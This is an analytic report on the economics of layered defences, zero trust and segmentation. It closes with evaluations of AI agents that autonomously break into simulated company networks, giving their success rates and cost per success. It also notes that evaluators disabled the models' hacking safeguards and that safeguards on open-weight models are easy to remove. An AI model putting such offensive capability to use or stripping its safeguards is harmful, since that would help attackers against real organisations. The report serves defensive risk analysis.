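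This encouraging result depends on the layers failing independently. To allow for layers that fail together, Lohn multiplies the chance of failure of each layer after the first by a factor f. In the example at the start of this section, f is 1 if the layers are independent and 100 if the same inputs pass both. If f is 5 in the three-layer system, each added layer stops only half of the attackers who reach it, rather than nine-tenths, and the chance that at least one of 100 attackers gets through rises from 10 percent to 92 percent.

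Lohn also argues that similarity among attackers helps the defender, because a layer that stops one will probably stop others like it. This makes it less likely that any attacker gets in, but if one does, the others may soon succeed by the same method.

The blockade model gives each attacker one chance at each layer and ignores how long an attack takes. The delay model assumes instead that every layer will eventually fall. The attacker keeps breaking layers while the defender keeps finding and repairing the broken ones. The more layers are broken, the more often the defender notices one, so the number of broken layers levels off. The defender is safe in this model if

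number of layers > time to discover and repair ÷ time to find and break

For example, if an attacker takes two days to break each layer and the defender takes ten days to discover and repair a broken one, the number of broken layers levels off at five. Six layers are then enough, even though the defender is five times slower than the attacker. But the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so ten attackers would require more than 50. Lohn concludes that organisations with many attackers can't rely on repairing layers as fast as attackers break them.

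The model also assumes that a broken layer stays visibly broken. An attacker who hides the damage can be caught only while working on the current layer, and the chance of getting through all n layers unnoticed is then

L = e^(−λτn)

where λ is the rate at which the defender notices an attack in progress and τ is the time the attacker spends on each layer. With discovery after ten days on average, two days per layer and six layers, this is e^(−1.2), or about 30 percent. Six layers were enough against a careless attacker, but a careful one gets through almost a third of the time. Doubling any one of the detection rate, the time per layer or the number of layers cuts the figure to about 9 percent, so a defender can choose whichever is cheapest to double.

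Layers that the attacker can solve in turn are worth more when the added delay gives the defender time to end the attack. In the two-layer example, suppose the attacker can't replace a closed account, so the first detection ends the attack. If the same inputs pass both layers, the attacker succeeds about 17 percent of the time. If the attacker must solve the layers one after the other, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The second layer only doubles the number of attempts, but the attacker has to avoid detection during both searches. The gain disappears if the attacker can open new accounts freely and carry on from the same point.

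### Models that charge for each layer

Other models assign each layer a cost and leave out probability. Agnarsson, Greenlaw and Kantabutra (2018), in *The complexity of cyber attacks in a new layered-security model*, model a system as nested containers, each of which may hold something valuable. Breaking into a container has a penetration cost, and the attacker must first break into every container around it. The attacker has a fixed budget and wins if the total value of what they reach passes a "game-over" threshold.

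The costs along a route add up, but the attacker pays for an outer layer only once. In an invented example, the outer layer costs $50,000 to breach and each of three databases inside it costs another $10,000. Breaching the first database then costs $60,000, and breaching all three costs $80,000. The outer layer accounts for most of the cost of reaching the first database but adds nothing to the cost of going on to the other two.

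Choosing the most valuable set of containers to break into within a budget is NP-hard in general, but easy if every layer costs the same to break. The general problem's difficulty gives the defender very little protection, because an attacker needs only a good enough attack, and Agnarsson and colleagues also give methods for finding attacks arbitrarily close to the best in reasonable time.

The model assumes that the attacker knows every cost in advance. Real attackers know less and so can do no better, which makes the model's answer cautious for the defender. The other assumptions are less safe. Each container can be reached in only one way, so the model leaves out routes around the layers. It also leaves out any trick that opens two layers for the cost of opening one.

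*The structure and topology of rooted weighted trees modeling layered cyber-security systems* (2018), by the same three researchers, examines where a defender should put the strongest layers and the most valuable assets. It shows that if the costs of breaking layers fall and the values of assets rise on the way in, the defender can't improve the arrangement by swapping neighbouring positions. The order doesn't change the total cost of breaking through every layer, but putting the most expensive layers first raises the cost to an attacker who stops partway.

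However, usually no single arrangement is best against every budget. Suppose a building has a side room, a front room, and a back room that opens only from the front room. The defender has two equally valuable secrets and three doors, which cost $10,000, $10,000 and $30,000 to break. If the secrets are in the front and back rooms, with the strong door on the front room, a thief needs $30,000 to steal one secret and $40,000 to steal both. If they are in the side and back rooms, with the strong door on the side room, a thief needs $20,000 to steal one and $50,000 to steal both. The first arrangement is better against a thief with $20,000 and the second is better against a thief with $40,000, so the defender has to decide which thief to defend against.

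All these models need a figure for each layer's strength. The computer scientist Bellovin doubts that software layers can be given one, because a single bug can break a program that has resisted attack for years. "Each layer's strength approximates zero, so adding them together doesn't help", he writes. This is a fair objection to adding up penetration costs and treating the total as a guarantee. It is too strong if it means that layers never help, since finding two bugs usually takes longer than finding one.

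### The case against more layers

A new layer can also make an attack cheaper. A security product is itself software, often with wide privileges, and it must handle whatever the attacker sends. In an attack tree, the product adds a step to some paths but may also add a new path. For an invented example, suppose breaking into a system costs $100,000. A new scanner raises this to $130,000 but contains a flaw that gives the attacker control for $70,000, so the system is now cheaper to attack. *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, warns that organisations add defences that bring little security, enlarge the attack surface and interfere with existing defences. It attributes this partly to manual configuration by people who don't fully understand how the products fit together.

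Johnston, who tested physical security at Argonne National Laboratory, worries more about how layers affect the people in charge. At least two dozen times, including at nuclear facilities, he saw a security manager watch a simple attack succeed, hear of a cheap fix, and reject it because there were other layers. If the managers of three layers all reason this way, none of the layers gets fixed. Guards may likewise leave a suspicious visitor for someone else to challenge. Spreading a budget over many layers may also leave each with too little money to work properly.

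He adds that layers often don't back each other up. A fence keeps outsiders away, while tamper-evident seals on the assets inside are meant mostly to reveal theft by insiders. Someone who counts these as two layers overestimates the protection against both kinds of thief, because each kind faces only one of them.

A white paper from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, goes further and says that defence in depth "as practiced" leaves an organisation more vulnerable. Its examples include successful attacks on the security company RSA and the US military. These show that layered defences can fail, but not that the same organisations would have been safer with fewer layers, as the claim requires.

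Most of the critics want better layers rather than a single one. Johnston accepts that layering may be the best choice after careful analysis, while a defender is still learning about a new system, or when every available measure is weak. He also thinks layers can deter an attacker who believes they are unrelated, even if they aren't. Frei told eWEEK that layered security "performs well if you do the right combinations", and his own figures support this, since most pairs of products missed far fewer exploits than one product alone.

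Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, propose a way to choose which security products to combine. They link the network traffic, files and emails that belong to the same attack, so that they can test very different products against it, and count how many attacks a new product catches that the existing ones miss. A product that catches only 20 percent of attacks may be worth buying if the existing ones miss all of those, whereas one that catches 95 percent may add nothing if they already catch the same attacks. The count covers only the attacks in the test, though, and an attacker who learns about the new product can look for an attack that it also misses.

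## What are zero trust and compartmentalisation worth in attacker cost?

Zero trust and compartmentalisation can make an intruder pay separately for each thing worth stealing, rather than once for everything. They can also limit the owner's losses from a break-in, a benefit the owner can rely on without knowing the intruder's costs.

Intruders usually break into whichever machine is easiest, such as a receptionist's laptop, then move through the network to the machine that holds what they want. This is called lateral movement. On a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, little stops them after the first break-in. In an attack tree, entering a flat network is a step that every theft shares, so it adds to the intruder's cost only once.

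### Checking every request

In the older design, a firewall guards the edge of the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the guidance from the US standards institute NIST, compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, so the trusted area behind it is small.

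The checkpoint consists of a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which opens or blocks the connection. Inside the decision point, a policy engine applies the organisation's rules and a policy administrator passes the result to the enforcement point. The rules can depend on who is asking, whether their device has known flaws, where and when the request comes from, and whether it fits the person's usual behaviour. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another.

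Under zero trust, an intruder who controls a laptop still needs an account with access to the next resource, and perhaps a second factor and an approved device. Each adds a required step to the attack tree. The cost of reaching a resource becomes the cost of taking over the cheapest account that can open it. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a human resources employee's login and computer may still be able to read the employee database.

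Zero trust systems can also check less often than the name suggests. Under the guidance, a system grants access for one session at a time and may last have evaluated the requester "sometime recently". An intruder who takes over a machine during an open session may not face a new check until the rules require one. Saltzer and Schroeder's caution about relying on remembered check results applies here too.

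The owner of a system can compartmentalise it by giving each part its own network, accounts and keys. Segmentation means dividing a network so that machines can connect only where the rules allow. It is called micro-segmentation when the divisions are as small as a single application or machine. The NIST guidance treats micro-segmentation as one way to build zero trust.

### Ten data stores

Suppose a company has ten data stores, each worth $100,000 to a thief, and breaking into its network costs the thief $50,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

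| Design | First store costs | All ten cost | Profit from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat network | $50,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| A $30,000 boundary around each store | $80,000 | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| A $110,000 boundary around each store | $160,000 | $1,150,000 | −$150,000 |
| The same, with a shared administration system that costs $120,000 to take over | $160,000 | $170,000 | $830,000 |

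With $30,000 boundaries, the theft costs seven times as much but is still profitable. With $110,000 boundaries, it is unprofitable because each store costs more to open than it is worth.

For n stores worth V each, with an entry cost E and a boundary cost B, the thief's profit is

profit = n(V − B) − E

The thief can profit from taking all ten stores if each boundary costs less than $95,000 to cross, but a single store is profitable only if its boundary costs less than $50,000. Between these two costs, the thief has to take several stores to recover the entry cost. If each boundary costs $80,000, each store leaves $20,000, so the thief needs at least three. In that case, a defender who always evicts intruders after the second store makes the attack unprofitable without strengthening any boundary.

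A thief who wants one particular item pays for fewer boundaries. A thief who knows which store holds it crosses only one of the ten $30,000 boundaries, for a total cost of $80,000. A thief who has to search the stores in random order opens 5.5 of them on average, for an average total of $215,000. Keeping the location secret therefore adds more to the attacker's cost in a divided system than in a flat one, where looking everywhere costs little extra.

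### Limiting the loss when the price is unknown

Few owners know whether a boundary would cost a thief $30,000 or $110,000, but they can still limit their losses by isolating their stores. If the owner loses what the thief gains, one successful break-in on the flat network can cost the owner $1 million, while a break-in to one isolated store costs $100,000. These losses are the same whether the thief spent $3,000 or $300,000 getting through the boundary.

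The limit applies to each store the thief opens. If the boundaries are cheap to cross, the thief may open all ten unless someone intervenes. Suppose the owner has a 20 percent chance, at each boundary, of noticing the thief and ending the attack before the store is lost. A thief who tries to take all ten then gets about 3.6 stores on average, worth $357,000. That average does not depend on the cost of a boundary either, as long as the thief is willing to keep paying it.

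The owner needs to know whether a thief who controls one store would also control another. This is easier to investigate than the thief's costs, because the owner can list the accounts, keys, software and administrators that the stores share. The list may miss an undiscovered flaw, but the owner can make it without guessing what a thief would pay.

### One system that opens every compartment

In the last row of the table, the boundaries are as strong as before, but the thief goes around them by taking over the administration system. This cuts the cost of reaching all ten stores from $1,150,000 to $170,000. Against a thief who wants everything, any boundary that costs more than $12,000 to cross is stronger than it needs to be, because crossing ten boundaries at $12,000 each already costs as much as taking over the administration system. The takeover also removes the limit on losses, since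 it alone exposes $1 million of data.

To make the theft unprofitable again, the company would have to make the administration system cost an attacker at least $950,000 to take over, which is the value of everything the system gives access to minus the cost of entry. A company that protects this system only as well as a typical store loses most of the benefit of its boundaries.

The company could instead split the administration between two separate systems, each covering five stores. If each system costs $120,000 to take over, an attacker would have to spend $290,000 to reach all ten stores, and one takeover would expose at most $500,000. The theft would still be profitable, but the split would partly restore the limit on what one takeover exposes.

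Zero trust makes this problem more important because it depends on central systems for identity and policy. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator could allow access that the rules would refuse, and that anyone who can change the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes. They recommend logging and auditing every change. They also warn that an attacker can use the tool that stores the rules to find out which accounts are most valuable to steal, so the thief in the example would not have to search. Software agents that help run the system are another weak point because they may log in with a single key, while a person would need a second factor.

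An ordinary account with too much access causes the same problem, so the boundaries add their full amount to the attacker's cost only if few accounts can cross more than one of them.

When NIST published its guidance, it was unclear how often intruders defeat zero trust in this way. Rose and colleagues listed questions that needed more research, including what a successful compromise looks like in an organisation that uses zero trust.

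### A timed test of segmentation

In *Quantifying the Impact of Micro-Segmentation*, the security-testing company Bishop Fox measured how much segmentation slows an intruder. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, commissioned the test and built the networks for it. A red team had to find a target on a network of about 100 machines, first without segmentation and then under three increasingly strict sets of rules. The team did not know the rules in advance, and Illumio rebuilt the network after each round.

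The full report, Bishop Fox's *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020), gives the times.

| Rules | Hours to reach the target |
|---|---|
| None (flat network) | 0.5 |
| Production machines separated from development machines | 1.5 |
| Each application also separated | 2.25 |
| Each tier of an application (web, processing, database) also separated | 4.75 |

These results are 3, 4.5 and 9.5 times the original half hour, so the increases are 200, 350 and 850 percent, not the 300, 450 and 950 percent that Bishop Fox reports. The strictest rules also reduced the number of services the team could find from 293 to 130.

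The team repeated the test of separated applications on larger networks, and needed 4.25 hours with 500 machines and 11 hours with 1,000. Bishop Fox compares the 11 hours with the half hour on the flat network and reports a 22-fold increase. But the flat network had only about 100 machines, so some of the increase may come from having more machines to search.

The same team tested each configuration only once. Practice may have made the later rounds faster, in which case the test understates the effect of the stricter rules. More importantly, the same login gave full control of every machine. Bishop Fox chose this so that the team's skill at stealing passwords would not affect the times. The test therefore measures the effect of the boundaries between machines without the identity checks that zero trust adds.

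The measured effect is small in money terms. The strictest rules increased the attacker's effort ninefold, but that added only 4.25 hours of work, which costs $425 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour. Bishop Fox found that stricter rules also produced more events for a defender to notice. The four extra hours would help a company that responds within hours, but not one that takes a week.

Many organisations are closer to the slow end. In a survey by Cisco, which sells segmentation products, organisations that had fully segmented their networks said they took 20 days on average to contain and recover from a breach, compared with 29 days for the others. The figures are self-reported, and because they include recovery time, they don't show how quickly anyone stopped an intruder. Organisations that finish a segmentation project may also be better at handling breaches for other reasons.

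### Making each compartment different

Compartments, like layers, can share a flaw. If all ten $110,000 boundaries run the same product, one exploit might cut the cost of crossing the other nine to $1,000 each, and reaching all ten stores would then cost the attacker $169,000. Defenders can use different software in different compartments to prevent this.

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) proposes several measures of how much such diversity hinders an attacker. The first is the time the attacker needs to control more than a tolerable share of the computers. The slow-down is how much longer this takes than on a network where every computer runs the same software versions. The extra cost is the number of additional exploits the attacker needs. The vulnerability tolerance is the largest share of software versions that can be flawed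 without the attacker controlling more than that tolerable share of the computers.

Chen and colleagues tested these measures in a simulation of 6,325 computers, linked in the same pattern as the users of two social networks. Each computer ran an operating system and one or two applications, and each program came in ten versions. Each of the 30 versions had a flaw that needed a different exploit. To measure the slow-down, they gave the attacker exploits for half of the flaws and ten programs that were already compromised. They averaged the results of 500 runs of each experiment.

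The table gives the results when the defender can tolerate losing a third of the computers. The last column comes from an experiment with 20 versions of each program.

| How the defender uses the versions | Slow-down (time steps) | Extra exploits (share of all 30) | Versions that may be flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns them once | 10 | 20% | 55% |
| Replaces some on a schedule | 10 | 30% | 60% |
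| Combines the schedule with detection | 269 | 30% | 75% |
| Replaces those that seem compromised | 412 | 40% | 80% |

Diversity alone slowed the attacker by only 10 steps. Detecting and replacing compromised programs caused most of the slowdown, even though the simulated detector missed 10 percent of them and raised false alarms at the same rate. But replacing programs on a schedule limited the damage best when the attacker had exploits for more than 21 of the 30 flaws.

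Scheduled replacement also takes a lot of work. To keep the attacker below a third of the computers, the defender had to replace half of the programs every two steps, or 90 percent of them every five. Replacing fewer programs, or replacing them less often, could be worse than leaving them alone, because a computer the attacker couldn't exploit might receive a version the attacker could. Replacement after detection required changing 0.7 to 59 percent of programs per step, depending on the detector's accuracy and the losses the defender would tolerate.

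These results can't supply a dollar figure for an attack tree, because a time step has no fixed length and the simulation gives every exploit the same cost. The simulation also assumes that different versions never share a flaw. When Chen and colleagues relaxed this assumption, they found that it had made diversity look more effective than it was.

A related study by Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found that software diversity doesn't always make a network safer, because the effect depends heavily on how secure the added versions are. One of the two most effective defences in its simulations was to block every function call or connection that nobody had explicitly authorised, a strict form of compartmentalisation. The other was to reduce the number of flaws or keep exploits from attackers.

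### What the defender pays

Before an organisation can check every request, it needs an inventory of its devices and software, reliable records of its users, and rules for what each user may do. Every boundary also hinders some legitimate work. Rose and colleagues note that an organisation could disconnect a resource from the network and allow access only from a directly connected terminal, but that this would be too restrictive in most cases. Repeated security demands can tire users and make them less productive.

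Central control creates a risk of outages as well as break-ins. If the policy engine or policy administrator becomes unreachable, the whole organisation could stop working. Running copies in several places reduces the risk of an outage, but each copy is another system to pay for and secure.

Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors for the 2020 guidance and concluded that zero trust products were not yet mature enough for widespread adoption. No vendor offered a complete solution, and products often connected through interfaces that one company controlled and could change. Buyers had no standards for judging whether products would work together, which made a multi-year move very difficult to plan. Vendors and buyers also lacked a shared vocabulary for writing the requirements.

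Segmentation projects also stall. Most respondents to the Cisco survey called segmentation a top priority, but only 33 percent said their organisations had fully implemented it both between large network zones and around individual systems.

An unfinished project leaves the attacker a cheaper route. Rose and colleagues expected attackers to concentrate on the parts of an organisation that still relied on the old perimeter. In the ten-store example, suppose the company has put $110,000 boundaries around six stores and left four on the flat network. A thief can still pay $50,000 to enter and take $400,000 of data. Even with nine stores protected, stealing the tenth store's data makes a profit of $50,000. The attack stays profitable until the last store has its boundary, but each store protected before then cuts what a thief can profitably take by $100,000.

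The first few divisions limit losses the most. Splitting the ten stores into two isolated groups halves the maximum value one breach can expose, from $1 million to $500,000. Splitting them into ten groups lowers it to $100,000. Dividing each store in half after that would require ten more compartments and lower the maximum by only another $50,000.

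## Where do attacker-cost figures come from, and how long do they hold?

The figures in an attack tree can come from market prices, timed attacks or expert judgement. None of these sources gives exactly what a particular attacker would pay, and AI models have begun to make hacking figures outdated within months.

### Market prices

Some attackers buy exploits instead of searching for flaws themselves, and exploit brokers sometimes publish what they will pay. These offers are partly advertisements, and they don't show whether anyone sold at that price or how much the broker's customer paid. Prices also depend on demand. An exploit for an obscure payroll program may be cheaper than one for a popular phone because hardly anyone wants it, even if both flaws took equally long to find.

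Software companies pay bug bounties to people who report flaws. A researcher may accept less from the company than from a broker, because reporting a flaw is legal, earns public credit and often requires only evidence of the flaw, not a dependable exploit. A bounty therefore tends to understate what an attacker would have to pay for the same flaw. A defender learns more from a bounty when people collect it. If a company pays $5,000 for one kind of flaw and gets ten valid reports a month (invented figures), some people can probably find one for less than $5,000. If nobody collects, the flaws may be rare, or the people who could find them may have better-paid work.

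Criminals advertise prices for stolen logins, rented malware and access to companies that have already been breached. These prices can understate an attacker's cost because some of the goods are fake or no longer work. Using invented figures again, if a login costs $20 and one in ten works, a working login costs $200 on average. A criminal who will attack any company can also buy whatever is cheapest, but a thief who wants the weights of one company's model may find no login to that company for sale. The first step of path A in the weight-theft tree, stealing a login for $5,000, could therefore cost far more than a typical advertised price.

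### Timed attacks

In the 1990s, Jonsson and Olovsson measured how long attacks took by inviting undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recording what the students did (*Security intrusion process*, 1997). From this and similar experiments, they proposed in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed except by luck. In the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so successes become rare again.

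During the standard phase, the times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution, as one would expect if an attacker's chance of success in the next hour didn't depend on how long they had already been trying. A single average then describes the whole phase. If the average is four hours (an invented figure), the chance of a break-in during the first hour is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22 percent. This average can't be used to estimate break-in times in the innovative phase, where a defender who has fixed every known flaw would hope to keep an attacker.

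Students probably need more hours than professionals, so their times overstate the labour in an attack. But the experiment leaves the risk of prison out of the attacker's cost, because the students were invited to attack.

Professional red teams are more skilled, but they have permission to attack. Bishop Fox's team also had a login that controlled every machine, so its times leave out the work of stealing one. An analyst who converts such times into money has to choose an hourly rate, and a consultancy's rate includes profit, insurance and report writing, which a criminal doesn't pay for.

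### Expert judgement

Some attacks are not sold openly and cannot be tested legally, so analysts have to ask experts about them. To study the theft of model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, senior staff at AI companies and two experts on insider threats. They scored the feasibility of each method of theft for each of five categories of attacker. RAND then showed experts the tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. The published scores are rounded averages.

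RAND also looked for evidence that someone had used each method in a real attack. For a few advanced methods, it relied on several experts who said that such attacks had happened but that the evidence wasn't public. Including these methods makes the list more complete than one based only on published cases, but outsiders can't check the experts' claims.

Seeing a tentative score can pull an expert's answer towards it. Most of the experts also commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that the experts agreed with it, or that nobody with the right knowledge looked at it. An analyst can use the scores to rule out steps that a given attacker couldn't take, but not to add up the cost of the remaining steps, because the scores are not in dollars.

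### Development cost and marginal cost

The price given for an attack may include the cost of developing the tools or only the cost of reusing them. In an invented example, an exploit costs $500,000 to develop and is used on 50 targets, and preparing and running each attack costs another $1,000. The price per attack is $501,000 if one target is assigned the full development cost, $11,000 if that cost is spread across all 50, and $1,000 if it is left out.

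| What the figure covers | Cost | Return if the target is worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Development and one attack | $501,000 | 0.2 |
| Average of 50 attacks | $11,000 | 9 |
| One more attack | $1,000 | 100 |

An attacker with other targets may still attack a company whose data is worth $100,000, even if the exploit costs more than that to develop, because the attacker can reuse it. The average cost per target helps predict whether anyone will develop the exploit. Once someone has it, the marginal cost helps predict whether they will attack one more company. An intelligence service may already own exploits, servers and training facilities for other operations, so adding up the price of everything from scratch would overstate the cost of its next attack.

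An attacker who uses an exploit risks losing it, because a victim may notice the attack and the software's vendor may then fix the flaw. If each attack has a 2 percent chance of exposing the exploit and a replacement costs $500,000, the risk of exposure adds an average of $10,000 to the cost of each additional attack, raising it from $1,000 to $11,000. A company that doubles the chance of exposure on its own network raises the cost of attacking it to $21,000 without fixing the flaw.

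This deterrent disappears when the vendor releases a fix. The attacker no longer has a secret to protect and can use the exploit freely on anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Other attackers can also study the fix to find the flaw, without paying the original $500,000.

### What AI agents can do, and for how much

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and act on the results over many steps. The cost of running an agent is the cost of its tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how difficult a hacking task these agents can complete.

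AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80 percent of the time with 2.5 million tokens. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

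In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by nearly six in a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so they could not show at what length it would start to fail. The estimate for long tasks is also weak because it depends on those six, few of which had timings from human experts.

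AISI has also tested whether agents can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation that AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A harder simulation, Zero Energy, followed later that year.

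| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Successful runs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
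| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not given |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of every ten runs of The Last Ones, so an attacker would need an average of 3.3 runs for each success. The updated version succeeded in six of every ten, which lowers the average to 1.7. If a run cost the same with both versions, the update halved the price of a successful attack in about a month.

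Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers gave it stronger protections and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), did not deliberately plant a route for the attacker to find. The agents started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

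#### The price of an attempt and the price of a success

The model with the lowest cost per attempt is often not the cheapest way to complete an attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones, a simulated network, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than the older Sonnet 4.5, so a $1.19 run is unlikely to get an attacker through the whole network.

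On easier tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, almost 45 times as much.

The security company Irregular recommends measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Its *When Success Rates Mislead* says this figure matters most for attackers with limited resources who try many systems and don't need to break into every one. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents that searched a whole web domain for flaws spent $1 to $10 per success, 2 to 2.5 times as much as when they had a single target, because they jumped from one part of the domain to another.

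The cost per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore choose the small budget, despite its lower success rate. But short attempts can't finish some tasks. In the same study, about 8 percent of tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

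The agent's price advantage over a person may shrink as attacks get longer. The Decoder reports an AISI finding that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a person a week. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, a million tokens replace an hour of work that would cost $100 at the wage assumed earlier, while a billion tokens cost $2,300 and replace a 40-hour week that would cost $4,000. The token counts are only orders of magnitude, and if a week-long task needs several billion tokens, the agent could cost more than the person.

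#### How cheap labour changes the attacker's cost

In the first worked example, labour made up $30,000 of the criminal's $100,000 cost. If an agent did that work for $1,000 (another invented figure), the criminal's cost would fall to $71,000 and the intelligence service's would fall from $38,000 to $21,000. The teenager who lacked the skill for the attack might now be able to buy that skill, although AISI didn't measure how much its agents would help a human attacker.

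Security controls that only add hours of work lose most of their value when AI can do that work. The strictest segmentation in Bishop Fox's test added 4.25 hours, or $425 of human labour. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour in Zero Energy, so 4.25 hours of its work would cost an attacker less than $50. Controls that increase the chance of arrest keep their value, at least against attackers the police can reach.

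AI may also reduce the cost of developing an exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Successful runs were much cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. If this continues, a broker's price list from before these models will overstate the cost of obtaining some exploits.

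### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and an agent lost nothing by setting off an alert. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff watched for the attack or responded to it. Help Net Security also reports that AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a security team that responds within an hour or two would have many chances to end it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

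A configuration error also gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that the agents in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise". In an attack tree, the $168 therefore covers only the steps after the attacker gets inside, and getting inside needs a separate leaf with its own cost.

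AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. An ordinary customer would have to get around those safeguards, but an attacker can instead wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, since safeguards are often easy to remove with access to the weights. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

Other omissions make the simulated attack look harder than a real one. Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the agent's results. Zero Energy also lacked the old, forgotten systems found in many real networks, and the NCSC thinks it may be more secure than many of those networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

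Reports of real attacks support the same conclusion. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI or being more willing to report it, and the number of attacks doesn't show what each one cost the attacker.

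### Gains for defenders

The owner of a network can run the same agents against it. At a few hundred dollars per test, the owner could test after every major change. Few companies could afford to hire a red team that often. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. A software vendor gains even more from finding a flaw first, because one fix can make the $500,000 exploit worthless against all 50 targets.

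But the fix protects only customers who install it, and cheaper searches don't speed up installation. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take internet-facing systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them. Many organisations are far from this standard. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, who blames "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections for the gaps that AI has exposed.

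Defenders with early access to the best closed models also have a head start until open-weight models catch up. That gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has already shortened. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Vendors and well-run companies that can fix the flaws the agents find will probably have an advantage over attackers, while attackers will probably have an advantage over everyone else.

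### Ranges, dates and attackers

A cost estimate is usable only if it includes a range, a date and an assumed attacker. For Zero Energy, the date would be December 2026, and the assumed attacker would have GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards and already be inside a small, unmonitored network. The fastest run cost about $50 in tokens, and the median run cost $168. The estimate doesn't apply to a criminal who is still outside the network, or to a company whose staff would notice the attack.

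A figure's date matters because some figures expire quickly. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An analyst can record what would invalidate each figure, such as a new model, a published exploit or a fall in token prices, and test how the tree would change if the figure fell.

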